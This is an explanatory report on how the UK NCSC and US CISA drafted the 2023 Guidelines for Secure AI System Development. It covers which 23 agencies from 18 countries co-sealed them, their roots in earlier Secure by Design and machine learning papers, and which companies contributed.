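# How the 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development were drafted and which countries endorsed them

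## What the guidelines are and what it means to co-seal them

The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* are 20 pages of recommendations for protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems against attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published them in November 2023 with 21 partner agencies, making 23 agencies from 18 countries in all. CISA released the guidelines on Sunday 26 November, and the NCSC released them the next day. Claire W linked them to the AI Safety Summit, which the UK had hosted at the start of the month, in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a post on the NCSC's blog that Monday. She also promised that the NCSC and CISA would review the guidelines regularly.

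The two agencies said they wrote separate advice on AI because developers were working fast and often treated security as secondary. AI systems also have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, or slip hidden instructions into the text a language model reads.

The guidelines cover all machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in data without a person programming the rules, but not older rule-based systems. CISA stressed in its announcement that they apply to all types of AI, "not just frontier models", the most advanced ones. NCSC and CISA arranged the recommendations by four stages in a system's life. At the design stage, developers work out who might attack the system and how, and consider security when they choose a model. During development, they check components from suppliers and keep records of models, datasets and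 prompts. At deployment, they protect the model from theft and tampering, plan for incidents, and release the system only after security testing. During operation and maintenance, the provider monitors inputs and outputs, issues updates and shares lessons with others. A "provider" is any organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Users, including firms that build products on someone else's model, often cannot see enough of a system to judge its risks. Providers should therefore take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, and where they cannot remove a risk, they should tell those users what they are accepting.

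### National cybersecurity agencies

A national cybersecurity agency is a government body that helps public services and companies resist cyberattacks and recover from them. The Czech agency NÚKIB, one of the 21 partners, is fairly typical. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database of states' cyber policies, it organises training and exercises, assesses risks, checks whether organisations comply with the Czech Cybersecurity Act and represents the country in international bodies. CISA has a broader remit that includes physical infrastructure such as pipelines. In its *2025-2026 International Strategic Plan* (2025), CISA also aimed to shape technical standards and guidelines abroad.

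Published advice matters a good deal to these agencies because many of them have little power to compel action. SC Media reported in *Joint alerts are the flip side of persistent engagement strategy* that US agencies often know much about current threats but neither make nor regulate the products that attackers exploit. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told the same conference that the federal government was "just a co-equal partner" in cybersecurity with business and with state and local authorities.

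Countries place their cyber security agencies in different parts of government. The heads of six agencies from English-speaking countries signed a statement on AI and cyber risk, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published on 22 June 2026 as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The version on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's website, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, lists each signatory's parent body. The Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British centres all belong to signals intelligence services, which intercept foreign communications; the British parent is GCHQ. The NSA, itself such a service, signed through its Cybersecurity Directorate. Only CISA, a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security, has no intelligence parent.

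The argument for putting defenders next to interceptors is that interceptors see attackers at work. The NSA calls its cooperation with companies "intel-driven cybersecurity". According to an HSToday account of the programme's first year, the NSA notices something in intercepted communications, its partners notice activity on their own networks, and the NSA needs both to understand an attack. NCSC-NZ's *Cyber Threat Reports* describe how New Zealand's centre, part of the country's signals intelligence bureau, concentrates on nationally significant organisations and on incidents that could cause harm at national level.

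NÚKIB also trains people and inspects regulated organisations, which is probably easier to do openly as a civilian agency than from inside a secret service. Its chain of command is ordinary too. The Czech government appoints the director, who answers to the prime minister, according to *7. hodina postaveni NÚKIB*, a set of Czech lecture slides. Most countries need both intelligence and open dealings with industry, so where a government places its agency determines which of the two the agency can readily draw on and which it must get from others.

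Both kinds of agency co-sealed the guidelines, as did some bodies of neither kind. The co-sealers included the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is a police and domestic security service, as well as Poland's digital ministry and a Polish research institute.

### How joint guidance comes about

Joint publication is routine in this field. In 2022/23 New Zealand's centre published seven advisories, five of them written with domestic or international partners, according to NCSC-NZ's *Cyber Threat Report 2022/2023*. *Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?* (Canbaz, Otal and colleagues, 2025) examines nine of the 14 joint advisories that CISA issued between November 2024 and August 2025. These advisories warn about particular attackers or weaknesses and are more urgent than general guidance. The nine advisories named 41 agencies in total. CISA and the FBI appeared on all nine, while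 the NSA and the British and Australian centres had each shared an advisory with 38 of the 40 other agencies. The sample overstates the American agencies' role because it comes from CISA's own archive, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

The regular core of these groups is the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members cooperate closely on signals intelligence, and most of their cyber centres belong to the services that do this work, so joint papers are easy for them to produce. Other countries join some of the papers. Uren (2024) described an Australian advisory on Chinese hacking to which German, Korean and Japanese agencies had added their names alongside the usual Five Eyes agencies, and saw the number of such outside co-authors growing. The guidelines follow the same pattern, with seven Five Eyes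 agencies at the top of the list of publishers and the other 16 below them in alphabetical order of country.

An agency that co-seals a joint document lets its name and emblem appear on it as one of the publishers. When announcing the guidelines, neither CISA nor Claire W explained how an agency comes to co-seal. The usual account is that a lead agency drafts the document, partners comment on it, and those willing co-seal it. Agencies' notices about other joint papers partly support this account, and NÚKIB's are among the more informative.

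NÚKIB's *The National Cyber and Information Security Agency of the Czech Republic Co-Seals* is a notice about three papers on network design. In it, the agency's director, Lukáš Kintr, called the papers the third co-sealed series "led by the Australian Signals Directorate", the parent of Australia's cyber centre. So one agency leads, and the other co-sealing agencies know which one. Kintr was pleased that NÚKIB "was able to contribute" to the second series, on tools that collect and analyse security records. This is consistent with NÚKIB having commented on a draft, but Kintr did not say what it contributed, and he might have said the same out of politeness if it had only approved a finished text.

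The last step, each agency's own decision, is easier to see because the names change from one paper to the next. British and US agencies joined the second Australian series, but NÚKIB listed neither country among the partners for the third. It did list Germany's federal security office, which was not on the second list. For a paper on devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls, NÚKIB listed two Dutch intelligence services that are in neither of the other groups. Kintr gave much the same reason for joining each time, which was that the recommendations matched standards NÚKIB already promoted. An agency in that position gives up very little by co-sealing and gains a text endorsed by more agencies than it could assemble alone.

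Agencies can also join a paper at different stages. CISA and its partners first issued their paper on secure software design in April 2023. When they revised it that October, CISA announced that eight more agencies had co-sealed it, after others had already settled its main ideas. NÚKIB joined a paper on software bills of materials, which are lists of the components inside a program, in September 2025. It had belonged since early that year to the international forum that developed the paper. The emblem on the cover looks the same in both cases, so it is poor evidence of how much work an agency did.

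People outside government can also comment. CISA published a draft of a list of bad practices in software security, which the FBI co-sealed. It described the draft as "non-binding" and invited the public to respond. The CISA (2025) update then added more bad practices and clearer deadlines for fixing known flaws.

Lead agencies have their own reasons for wanting other agencies to co-seal their guidance. At the conference that SC Media covered, Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, spoke about a subject on which companies already faced too much conflicting advice. The agencies responded by presenting a joint position. CISA also treats the number of partner states that adopt its secure-design principles as a measure of its own success.

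### Lead agency, co-sealer, contributor and state party

The guidelines have two lists of organisations near the front, one of publishers and one of acknowledgements. Press reports have often combined the lists or mistaken them for the signatures on a treaty, so four roles need to be distinguished.

The lead agency starts the work and controls the text. The NCSC comes first and CISA second on the list of publishers, ahead of "the following international partners". There are small signs that the NCSC was the senior of the two. The document is Crown copyright, and the disclaimer names only the NCSC, referring to the rest as "authoring organisations". The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, in *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), called the document an NCSC-led product. Others credited the two agencies more equally. CISA's press release presented the guidelines as a joint release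 by the two agencies, "formulated in cooperation with" the other 21, and SOFTIC, a Japanese software law centre, wrote that the NCSC and CISA had mainly prepared them.

A co-sealing agency is any of the 23 publishers, including the two leads. In the disclaimer, NCSC and CISA call all of them "authoring agencies", a term that concerns responsibility and doesn't show who wrote which page. Canbaz and colleagues similarly count every agency on an advisory as an equal co-author. Agencies co-seal in their own names, so one country can appear several times, as the United States does with CISA, the NSA and the FBI. Singapore's agency used the word "endorsed" instead, and Japan's cybersecurity centre announced that it had "signed", according to SOFTIC. NÚKIB uses "co-seals" in the headline of its notice on network design and "signed" in the text below. The verbs are interchangeable in practice, so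 Industrial Cyber didn't change the meaning when it replaced CISA's "co-sealed" with "co-signed" in *CISA, NCSC roll out guidelines for secure AI system development*.

A contributor is a company or research institute that helped to develop the text without publishing it. The acknowledgements list Google, OpenAI and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. CISA has a standing channel for such help, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, whose industry members include cybersecurity companies and infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*. CISA's *JCDC Success Stories* reports that hundreds of the collaborative's participants gave input on the secure-design paper. Giving input does not commit a company to the result, and the acknowledgements in the guidelines record only that the organisations "contributed to the development" of the text. Canbaz and colleagues excluded such acknowledgements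 from their data so as to count only formal authorship by agencies. Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security* wrongly reported that the NCSC and CISA had brought tech companies and governments together to "countersign" the document. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* correctly reported that agencies endorsed the document and companies contributed to it.

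The guidelines have no state parties, which are countries that have accepted an agreement with other countries through someone entitled to bind them. Agencies published the guidelines, the recommendations are addressed to providers of AI systems, and no clause commits a government to do anything. *Re-ordering accountability*, a cyber diplomacy article on how states jointly blame others for cyberattacks, makes a related distinction, separating joint technical advisories from synchronised national statements and from endorsements by an alliance.

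News coverage blurred this distinction more than any other. AFCEA's *AI Cybersecurity* announced that "22 Nations" had signed a landmark agreement, apparently because it added the United States to the "21 other agencies and ministries" in CISA's press release and counted each as a country. Computerworld's *US, UK, Japan, and other major powers sign AI security accord* gave the correct number of countries, 18, but described an "international agreement" among 22 law enforcement and intelligence agencies, although neither CISA nor the Polish ministry involved is that kind of agency. Researchers might also use Digital Policy Alert's database to count international commitments on AI, and its entry *Adopted Guidelines for secure AI system development* wrongly classifies the document as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement".

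## The earlier papers and summits from which the coalition grew, 2022 to early November 2023

The guidelines drew on earlier British and American work. The NCSC had written technical advice on machine learning, and CISA had recruited other agencies to co-seal a paper on ordinary software. These efforts came together in 2023, while governments were also negotiating political statements on AI. More than half of the agencies that co-sealed the guidelines had already co-sealed CISA's paper.

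### The NCSC's machine learning principles

The NCSC published its *Principles for the security of machine learning* without partners in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its staff had "red teamed" a generic machine learning project, going through the steps of building and running a system to look for places where an attacker could interfere. They hoped this would produce advice that applied to many kinds of data, model and setting. They left out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because developers build such systems differently.

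Kate S, the NCSC's data science research lead, wanted its machine learning security principles to "bring awareness of adversarial ML attacks and defences" to everyone who builds, runs or retires a machine learning system, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *National Cyber Security Centre publishes machine learning security principles*. The NCSC offered neither a checklist nor a way to grade systems. A machine learning specialist told Tech Monitor that the principles pointed in a good direction but were "vague" on details.

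Much of this advice went into the guidelines 15 months later. In 2022 the NCSC told developers to secure their supply chain, secure their infrastructure and track their assets. All three became headings in the guidelines, the last expanded to "Identify, track and protect your assets". The guidelines also repeat, almost word for word, the earlier advice to document the "creation, operation and lifecycle management" of assets, which now covers prompts as well as models and datasets. NCSC and CISA kept the advice to log users' queries and share lessons learned, and referred readers to the principles for help choosing a model's architecture.

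The 2023 Guidelines widened the scope to all types of machine learning, which brought in reinforcement learning. They also dropped the separate stage for the end of a system's life, and they mention decommissioning only briefly, under the heading of technical debt.

The NCSC later revised the principles to fit the guidelines. The newer edition, *Machine learning principles*, follows the guidelines' four stages and adds a fifth part on a system's end of life. In it the NCSC wrote that the principles "help underpin" the guidelines. The shared wording supports this claim, though an agency may exaggerate the influence of its own work.

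### The Secure by Design paper

CISA's line of work began with *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which ten agencies from seven countries published on 13 April 2023. Besides CISA, they were the NSA and the FBI, the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and two bodies from New Zealand. The seven countries were the Five Eyes members plus Germany and the Netherlands. Three CISA advisers wrote on the agency's website that having ten agencies on one document was a record for them.

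The agencies objected that software manufacturers usually sold products with flaws, repaired the flaws after customers had installed the products, and left customers to apply the repairs at their own expense. The manufacturer of a product that is secure by design makes customers' security a business goal before development starts. The agencies added the idea of "secure by default", meaning that a product is safe to use as it comes, with no extra charge for security features. They compared these features to the seatbelts in a new car.

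They set out three principles for manufacturers:

1. **Take ownership of customers' security outcomes.** Customers should not have to buy extra products or work through a complicated guide to make software safe.
2. **Embrace "radical transparency and accountability".** Manufacturers should publish complete and accurate records of the flaws in their products. The agencies warned against treating a large number of records as a bad mark, since it can also show that people are checking the code properly.
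3. **Build the organisational structure and leadership to achieve these goals.** Senior executives should take charge of product security, because engineers lower down cannot set a company's priorities.

CISA's three advisers admitted that none of this was new. Other industries call it product quality or safety engineering, and software specialists had made the same complaints for decades. The advisers attributed the slow progress to many causes, all involving economic incentives. The principles were voluntary, so they did not change those incentives directly. But Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that observers saw the principles as a first step in the Biden administration's push to make manufacturers legally liable for security flaws.

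NCSC and CISA put the three principles in both the summary and the introduction of the guidelines. They also reused a sentence from the April paper, in which the agencies had told manufacturers to acquire "well-secured" software components from "verified commercial, open source, and other third-party developers". The guidelines add hardware, models, data and external interfaces to the list of components. NCSC and CISA acknowledged that the April paper was also the source of the rule that providers should be responsible for the security of users further down the supply chain.

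The principle of transparency may have displaced a theme from 2022. That year, the NCSC advised developers to "minimise an adversary's knowledge", because an attacker who knows which public model a system is based on can practise on a similar one. The guidelines omit that heading. Their nearest advice is to avoid giving users more detail in a system's outputs than they need. The NCSC evidently considered the 2022 advice compatible with transparency, since it kept both in its later edition of the principles.

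CISA and its partners published a revised edition of the Secure by Design paper in mid-October 2023. According to OpenSSF, a foundation for open source software security, it grew from 14 pages to 36 after hundreds of people and organisations sent comments. The three principles stayed the same, and most of the new material was about how a manufacturer could show customers that it was following them.

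Eight more organisations co-sealed this edition, and several described their part in statements that CISA published. David Koh, head of Singapore's agency, said the agency had collaborated with CISA and others "to develop the guide". Choi Kwang Hee of the Korea Internet & Security Agency spoke of "reviewing" it and planned a Korean version. Atsuo Suzuki, head of Japan's cybersecurity centre, was pleased with the "joint sealing" and noted that Japan's strategy already contained the idea. Gaby Portnoy promised that Israel's directorate would encourage manufacturers in the country's market to adopt the guidance. It is hard to tell from these statements, as from NÚKIB's notices, how much any of the organisations changed the text.

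Accounts of the October edition differ on the number of partners. The NSA (2023) listed 17 agencies and left out Norway's, and OpenSSF also counted 17. The totals in CISA's announcement and in *Principles and approaches for secure by design software* (2023), from New Zealand's NCSC, both come to 18. The higher figure is right, because CISA named Norway among the partners and quoted the director of the Norwegian centre. Axios wrote that CISA had published the paper with "13 other governments". There were 12, and Axios probably counted a regional network run by the Organization of American States (OAS) as the thirteenth.

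### Who moved from one document to the other

Thirteen countries and the OAS network backed the October edition of the Secure by Design paper. Less than six weeks later, 18 countries backed the guidelines. The British press release, NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, lists them by name. The table compares the agencies that co-sealed the two documents. Its second column gives the month of the Secure by Design edition that each agency first joined.

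| Country or body | Secure by Design paper | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA, NSA, FBI (April) | The same three |
| United Kingdom | NCSC (April) | The same |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre (April) | The same |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (April) | The same |
| New Zealand | NCSC-NZ and CERT NZ (April) | NCSC-NZ only |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (April) | The same |
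| Netherlands | National Cyber Security Centre (April) | None |
| Czech Republic | NÚKIB (October) | The same |
| Israel | National Cyber Directorate (October) | The same |
| Japan | National cybersecurity centre and JPCERT/CC, an incident response centre (October) | National cybersecurity centre and the Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat |
| Norway | National Cyber Security Centre (October) | The same |
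| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency (October) | The same |
| South Korea | Korea Internet & Security Agency (October) | National Intelligence Service |
| OAS | CSIRTAmericas Network (October) | None |
| Chile | None | Government incident response team |
| Estonia | None | Information System Authority and National Cyber Security Centre |
| France | None | National cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) |
| Italy | None | National Cybersecurity Agency |
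| Nigeria | None | National Information Technology Development Agency |
| Poland | None | Ministry of Digital Affairs and NASK research institute |

Twelve countries had agencies behind both the October paper and the guidelines. Chile, Estonia, France, Italy, Nigeria and Poland joined for the guidelines, while the Netherlands and the OAS network supported only the October paper. Thirteen of the 23 agencies behind the guidelines had co-sealed the October paper. South Korea's internet security agency co-sealed that paper, and its intelligence service supported the guidelines.

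The Dutch absence from the co-sealers is the odd one, because the Netherlands had supported the principles behind the guidelines from the start and had helped to publish those principles. In CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023), Hans de Vries, the director of the Dutch centre, recommended security by design as a starting point for software developers. The NCSC gave no reason for the absence in its press release.

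The OAS network linked government incident response teams from 21 countries in the Americas. Chile's team joined the guidelines in its own name, so Latin America was still represented on the list, though much less broadly. The NCSC was presenting the list by country, which may partly explain why the regional network wasn't on it.

With the addition of France and Italy, the guidelines had the backing of an agency from every G7 country. The NCSC highlighted this in its press release, along with the inclusion of agencies "from the Global South". The number of European Union countries rose from three to six. The NSA said CISA had written the Secure by Design paper, while the NCSC described the guidelines as "UK-led". The British were therefore leading a larger group that included most of the members the Americans had assembled.

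### Cameron's speech and CISA's case that AI is software

Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, applied the Secure by Design idea to AI in a speech in London in June 2023. Cameron (2023), in *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, compared the growth of AI with that of the internet in the 1990s, when people assumed the internet would be benign and gave little thought to security. She said attackers were still exploiting weaknesses from that time. "We cannot rely on our ability to retro-fit security" into AI, she said, or expect individual users to carry the risk alone.

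Cameron presented secure by design as the shared position of the United States and all the Five Eyes. She did not announce any joint guidelines, but said the NCSC's advice on AI would "go much further". She also warned that developers in a hurry often treat security as "a secondary consideration". NCSC and CISA used nearly the same sentence in the guidelines, with its two halves reversed. The NCSC's press release for the guidelines referred to her warning and presented them as an effort to address the problem.

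The NCSC was also extending its advice to language models. Its blog post *Thinking about the security of AI systems* referred to the 2022 principles on the danger of corrupted training data and warned that no known measure fully removes the risk of prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. The NCSC and CISA later used both attacks as examples in the guidelines.

CISA put more weight on what AI has in common with other software. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post CISA published on 18 August 2023, Lai and Spring argued that AI is "a type of software system" and that its makers should start with the security practices they already have. They considered an attacker who wants a model to misread an image. The attacker could design an input that fools the model, but could also use a well-known flaw to break into the computer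 it runs on and change the result there. Defences specific to AI are therefore most useful when the rest of the system is already secure. Lai and Spring accepted that some problems peculiar to AI, such as deceptive inputs, would still remain.

NCSC and CISA differed in emphasis, and the guidelines accommodate both by describing "novel security vulnerabilities" that developers must consider "alongside standard cyber security threats". The guidelines also include some of CISA's thinking and wording. Their definition of machine learning uses a phrase from Lai and Spring's post, that such software generates "predictions, recommendations, or decisions based on statistical reasoning". Lai and Spring had also called AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, meaning engineering shortcuts that take more work to fix later. The guidelines have a section on technical debt, which cites the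 Google research paper that used the credit card comparison as its title.

CISA maintained this position through the autumn. The October edition of the Secure by Design paper explicitly covered the makers of AI systems and models, and Axios quoted its statement that "fundamental security practices still apply" to them. Lai and Spring had used that phrase in August, and it appears again in the agency's Roadmap for AI, a plan for its own work in 2023 and 2024, which CISA (2023) released on 14 November.

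Most of the Roadmap concerns domestic tasks, such as using AI to defend government networks, assessing risks to critical infrastructure and hiring people with AI expertise. On work abroad, CISA (2023) undertook to "co-develop and co-seal" advice on AI security with foreign agencies and others in the US government. It proposed to judge its progress partly by the share of its AI guidance produced with such partners. It also planned to make AI security part of its Secure by Design programme. The guidelines met all of these aims 12 days later, so CISA must have been describing work that was already nearly finished.

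### The political initiatives

When Claire W introduced the guidelines, she linked them to four political initiatives from 2023, some of which had much more to do with security than others.

The earliest were the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in July. Eight more companies joined in September, and several from the two rounds later contributed to the guidelines. CISA's Roadmap summarises the commitments as ensuring that products are safe before release, building systems that "put security first" and earning the public's trust. Claire W wrote that the guidelines "build upon" these commitments, while CISA described the guidelines as complementing them. CISA's description is safer, because the agencies were explaining in detail how a developer might take security seriously, as the companies had promised to do.

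The G7's Hiroshima Process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. Both documents aimed to promote safety, security and trustworthiness. NCSC and CISA listed both as further reading, and Claire W called the guidelines complementary to the code because of their "specific and in-depth focus on cyber security". The code covers a wider range of risks than the guidelines, which apply to all machine learning rather than only the most advanced systems.

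President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October. According to CISA, it directed the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, to promote AI safety standards around the world and to protect US networks and critical infrastructure. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines on AI, according to a note by NCSC and CISA. The order gave CISA a clear mandate to promote joint guidance abroad, but it was signed only 27 days before the guidelines were published, probably too late to have affected much of their content.

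The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. The British government had called it to agree on next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The resulting declaration, which the government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), opens with the statement that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible.

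Claire W's statement that the summit had "stressed the importance" of secure by design seems generous, because the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the first day's eight roundtables, uses the phrase only once. It appears in one of six points from the fifth roundtable, on what frontier developers should do, chaired by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. Participants called better cybersecurity, "including secure by design principles", one of the foundational measures for all frontier developers. Elsewhere, the summaries mostly discuss cybersecurity in terms of the danger that people will use AI to carry out cyberattacks.

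### Whether the guidelines came out of Bletchley

The guidelines appeared less than four weeks after the summit, and the British government linked the two. The NCSC announced that the guidelines "build on AI Safety Summit to establish global collaboration on AI". In the same press release, Donelan said that, just weeks after Bletchley, the United Kingdom was "once again uniting nations and companies".

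The earlier documents make this unlikely. The guidelines' advice on machine learning goes back to August 2022, their three principles to April 2023 and their definition of machine learning to August 2023. Twelve of the 18 countries had worked with CISA on the Secure by Design paper by mid-October. Four weeks would also have been very little time to draft 20 pages, consult 17 companies and research institutes and get approval from 23 agencies. The summit concentrated on frontier AI, whereas the guidelines cover any machine learning system. Of the four officials quoted in the NCSC's press release (Donelan, Cameron, Easterly and Alejandro Mayorkas, the US homeland security secretary), only Donelan mentioned Bletchley.

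Journalists traced the guidelines to other sources. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that they built on CISA's Roadmap, the executive order, a Singaporean testing toolkit called AI Verify and a European framework for AI security. The guidelines list the last two as further reading, which shows only that the drafters knew of them. The Roadmap had come out less than two weeks before the guidelines. TechRepublic was more accurate when it traced the approach to existing frameworks from the NCSC, CISA and other cybersecurity agencies.

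The summit may still have helped with recruitment and timing. Cameron looked forward to it in her June speech, so the NCSC knew months ahead that the British government would seek international agreement on AI that year. On the second day of the summit, leaders from ten countries and the European Union, together with AI companies, backed cooperation on testing new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (2023). Agencies from all ten countries co-sealed the guidelines later that month. Eight of the ten countries had been partners in the October paper. The summit could have made it easier for agencies from the other two, France and Italy, to join, although the NCSC credited it only in general terms.

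## How the text was drafted and what companies and research institutes contributed

The NCSC and CISA have not published drafts of the guidelines, the comments they received or the dates of any consultations. The remaining evidence is the agencies' statements at the launch, the references in the document, and small differences between the copies that partners put online. It suggests that the NCSC was the main author and CISA its closest partner. It also identifies the companies and institutes that helped, but shows very little about what they contributed.

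### Who held the pen

British officials gave the NCSC most of the credit, while American officials described a joint effort. In its press release, the NCSC called the guidelines "UK-developed" and said it had led the work and developed the text with CISA. CISA announced "a landmark collaboration" between the two agencies, and Easterly said both had led it. According to Nextgov's *US and UK release joint guidelines for secure-by-design AI* (2023), the two agencies created the guidelines "in tandem", with input from the other 21 agencies.

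The British and American governments both had a reason to claim the lead. Donelan called the United Kingdom "an international standard bearer on the safe use of AI". Nextgov reported that experts thought the United States must lead in developing global standards for such technologies. The NCSC and CISA press releases share most of their quotations, but CISA left out the later part of Donelan's, about Bletchley and about uniting nations and companies. The NCSC described the guidelines as "UK-led" in its release but also included Easterly's claim of joint leadership.

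The order of names in an agency's own announcement is poor evidence of who wrote the document. The NSA (2023) listed itself ahead of the NCSC and CISA in its headline, but wrote further down that those two agencies had co-authored the document "with NSA and other partners". It also recommended the guidelines for national security systems, the Department of Defense and defence contractors, a readership neither lead agency mentioned.

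Partners with less at stake tend to favour the British account, in which the NCSC led the work. Singapore's agency, for example, called the NCSC and CISA guidelines NCSC-led. The English half of SOFTIC's note credits the two agencies equally, but the Japanese half describes the NCSC as preparing the guidelines with CISA and others.

The document also looks British. It uses British spelling throughout and writes "cyber security" as two words, where CISA normally writes one. The last page lists only the NCSC's web address and social media accounts. The references include six pieces of NCSC guidance, on subjects from supply chains to cryptographic keys. Apart from the Secure by Design paper, which both agencies co-sealed, the only CISA references are its performance goals and a web page. The references also include three publications by another American agency, the National Institute of Standards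 and Technology (NIST). The guidelines use one of these, on secure software development, and an NCSC guide as models for their recommendations.

These details show which agency edited the final text. Americans may still have written whole passages, since a British editor would have standardised the spelling anyway, and the definition of machine learning shares a phrase with CISA's August post. The two governments may also have meant different things by "led". If the NCSC led the writing while CISA brought in many of the partners from its Secure by Design paper, both governments' accounts are fair. No official has described the work as divided this way, but it fits the evidence better than an even split of the drafting.

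### What the record shows about the drafting

In its press release, the NCSC promised a blog post from "key NCSC officials who worked on the product". The post that appeared that day, by Claire W of the NCSC's cyber policy team, is the closest thing to a first-hand account. She wrote that the NCSC and CISA had developed the guidelines "in partnership with international agencies". She did not say when the work began, who attended the meetings or which agency proposed what. She also did not mention any help from companies, although the NCSC's press release prominently featured the words "Written in partnership with industry". CISA's press release doesn't mention the companies either.

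The drafters were still editing during the final four weeks, since the guidelines cite two documents issued on 30 October. In one note NCSC and CISA refer to President Biden's executive order of that date, and their reading list includes the Hiroshima code of conduct, which G7 leaders issued the same day. It is harder to establish when the drafting started. The guidelines share wording with Cameron's June speech and CISA's August post. The drafters probably borrowed it from them, though Cameron's speechwriters and CISA's bloggers may already have been working from an early draft.

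Two mistakes in the document suggest that nobody checked every page closely. In the reading list, the description of a NIST paper on attacks against machine learning was evidently copied by accident from an international standard on AI life cycles two entries above. The list of publishers also names the FBI as the "Federal Bureau of Investigations", with an extra "s", and the error remains in the copy on the FBI's own website. Staff at 23 agencies and 17 contributors had some opportunity to notice these mistakes, but they may have read the recommendations more carefully than the front and back matter, or many of them may have seen the document only when it was almost finished.

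More evidence is unlikely to come from the British side. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, an NCSC presentation on a later British code, carries a notice that it is exempt from the act, even though Poland's NASK institute put it online. CISA has to answer requests under American law, but that law lets agencies withhold many internal drafts.

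The history of that later code is much easier to follow. The UK government asked for views on a draft and published a response, which reported that respondents had warned the market might not supply the skills needed to implement the code. After considering the comments, the government revised the code, commissioned a guide to help smaller firms in particular, and added a principle on the end of an AI system's life. The NCSC slides name John Sotiropoulos of the software security group OWASP as the person who led work on the guide, and they list the three public bodies that reviewed it. A reader can connect at least some of the comments to changes in the text, which is impossible for the 2023 guidelines. Those guidelines had also covered the end of a system's life only briefly. An open consultation in 2023 might have exposed that gap sooner, but it would have taken months, and the NCSC and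 CISA may not have thought they had that long.

### The contributors

In the copy on the FBI's website, NCSC and CISA thank 17 organisations for contributing to the guidelines. Eleven are companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind (owned by Google), IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. They include the developers of the best-known language models of the time, as well as Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments.

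The other six contributors are research bodies. The Alan Turing Institute is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. RAND is an American policy research organisation, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology does similar work on a smaller scale. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute works mainly for the US Department of Defense. The last two are Stanford University's Center for AI Safety and its Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance.

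Of the 17 contributing companies and institutes, 15 are American. The other two, the Alan Turing Institute and the American-owned Google DeepMind, are based in London. The other 16 of the 18 countries whose agencies published the guidelines had no company or institute among the contributors, though Poland's NASK research institute co-sealed the document. The two lead agencies probably asked organisations they already knew. They may also have wanted the companies with the most advanced models, nearly all of which were American. The guidelines were meant for developers everywhere, but developers outside the United States and the United Kingdom had no visible part in writing them.

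By September 2023, 15 companies had already made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Eight of them are among the 17 contributors to the guidelines: Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The other seven, which are not among the contributors, are Adobe, Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI. Databricks and Imbue contributed to the guidelines without having made the commitments.

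Meta and Nvidia are the most surprising absences. Nvidia designed most of the chips on which developers trained large models, and NCSC and CISA include hardware in their advice on supply chains. Meta had released powerful language models that anyone could download. Much of the deployment section is about preventing model theft, which is of little use to a developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). A company in Meta's position might have asked for more on the security of openly released models. Either company may have declined an invitation, or helped informally without being thanked.

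### The changing list of contributors

Amazon was on the list at first. AI Business' *Build More Secure AI*, a news report on the launch, named Amazon and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, among the organisations that had assisted. ASIS International also named Amazon. Brodie, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, wrote that 19 organisations had cooperated on the document, including Amazon. Computer Weekly and Global Relay gave the same short list of companies, with Amazon on it, in wording so similar that they should count as one source.

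Adding Amazon and Hugging Face to the 17 names in the FBI's copy gives exactly the 19 that Brodie counted, so it is unlikely that the press made a mistake about one company. Adding Meta or Nvidia would bring the total above 19, so neither was on the longer list.

The two companies' names disappeared from NCSC and CISA's guidelines within about three days. CISA released the document on 26 November, and a copy dated 29 November, posted by the American Hospital Association, includes neither name.

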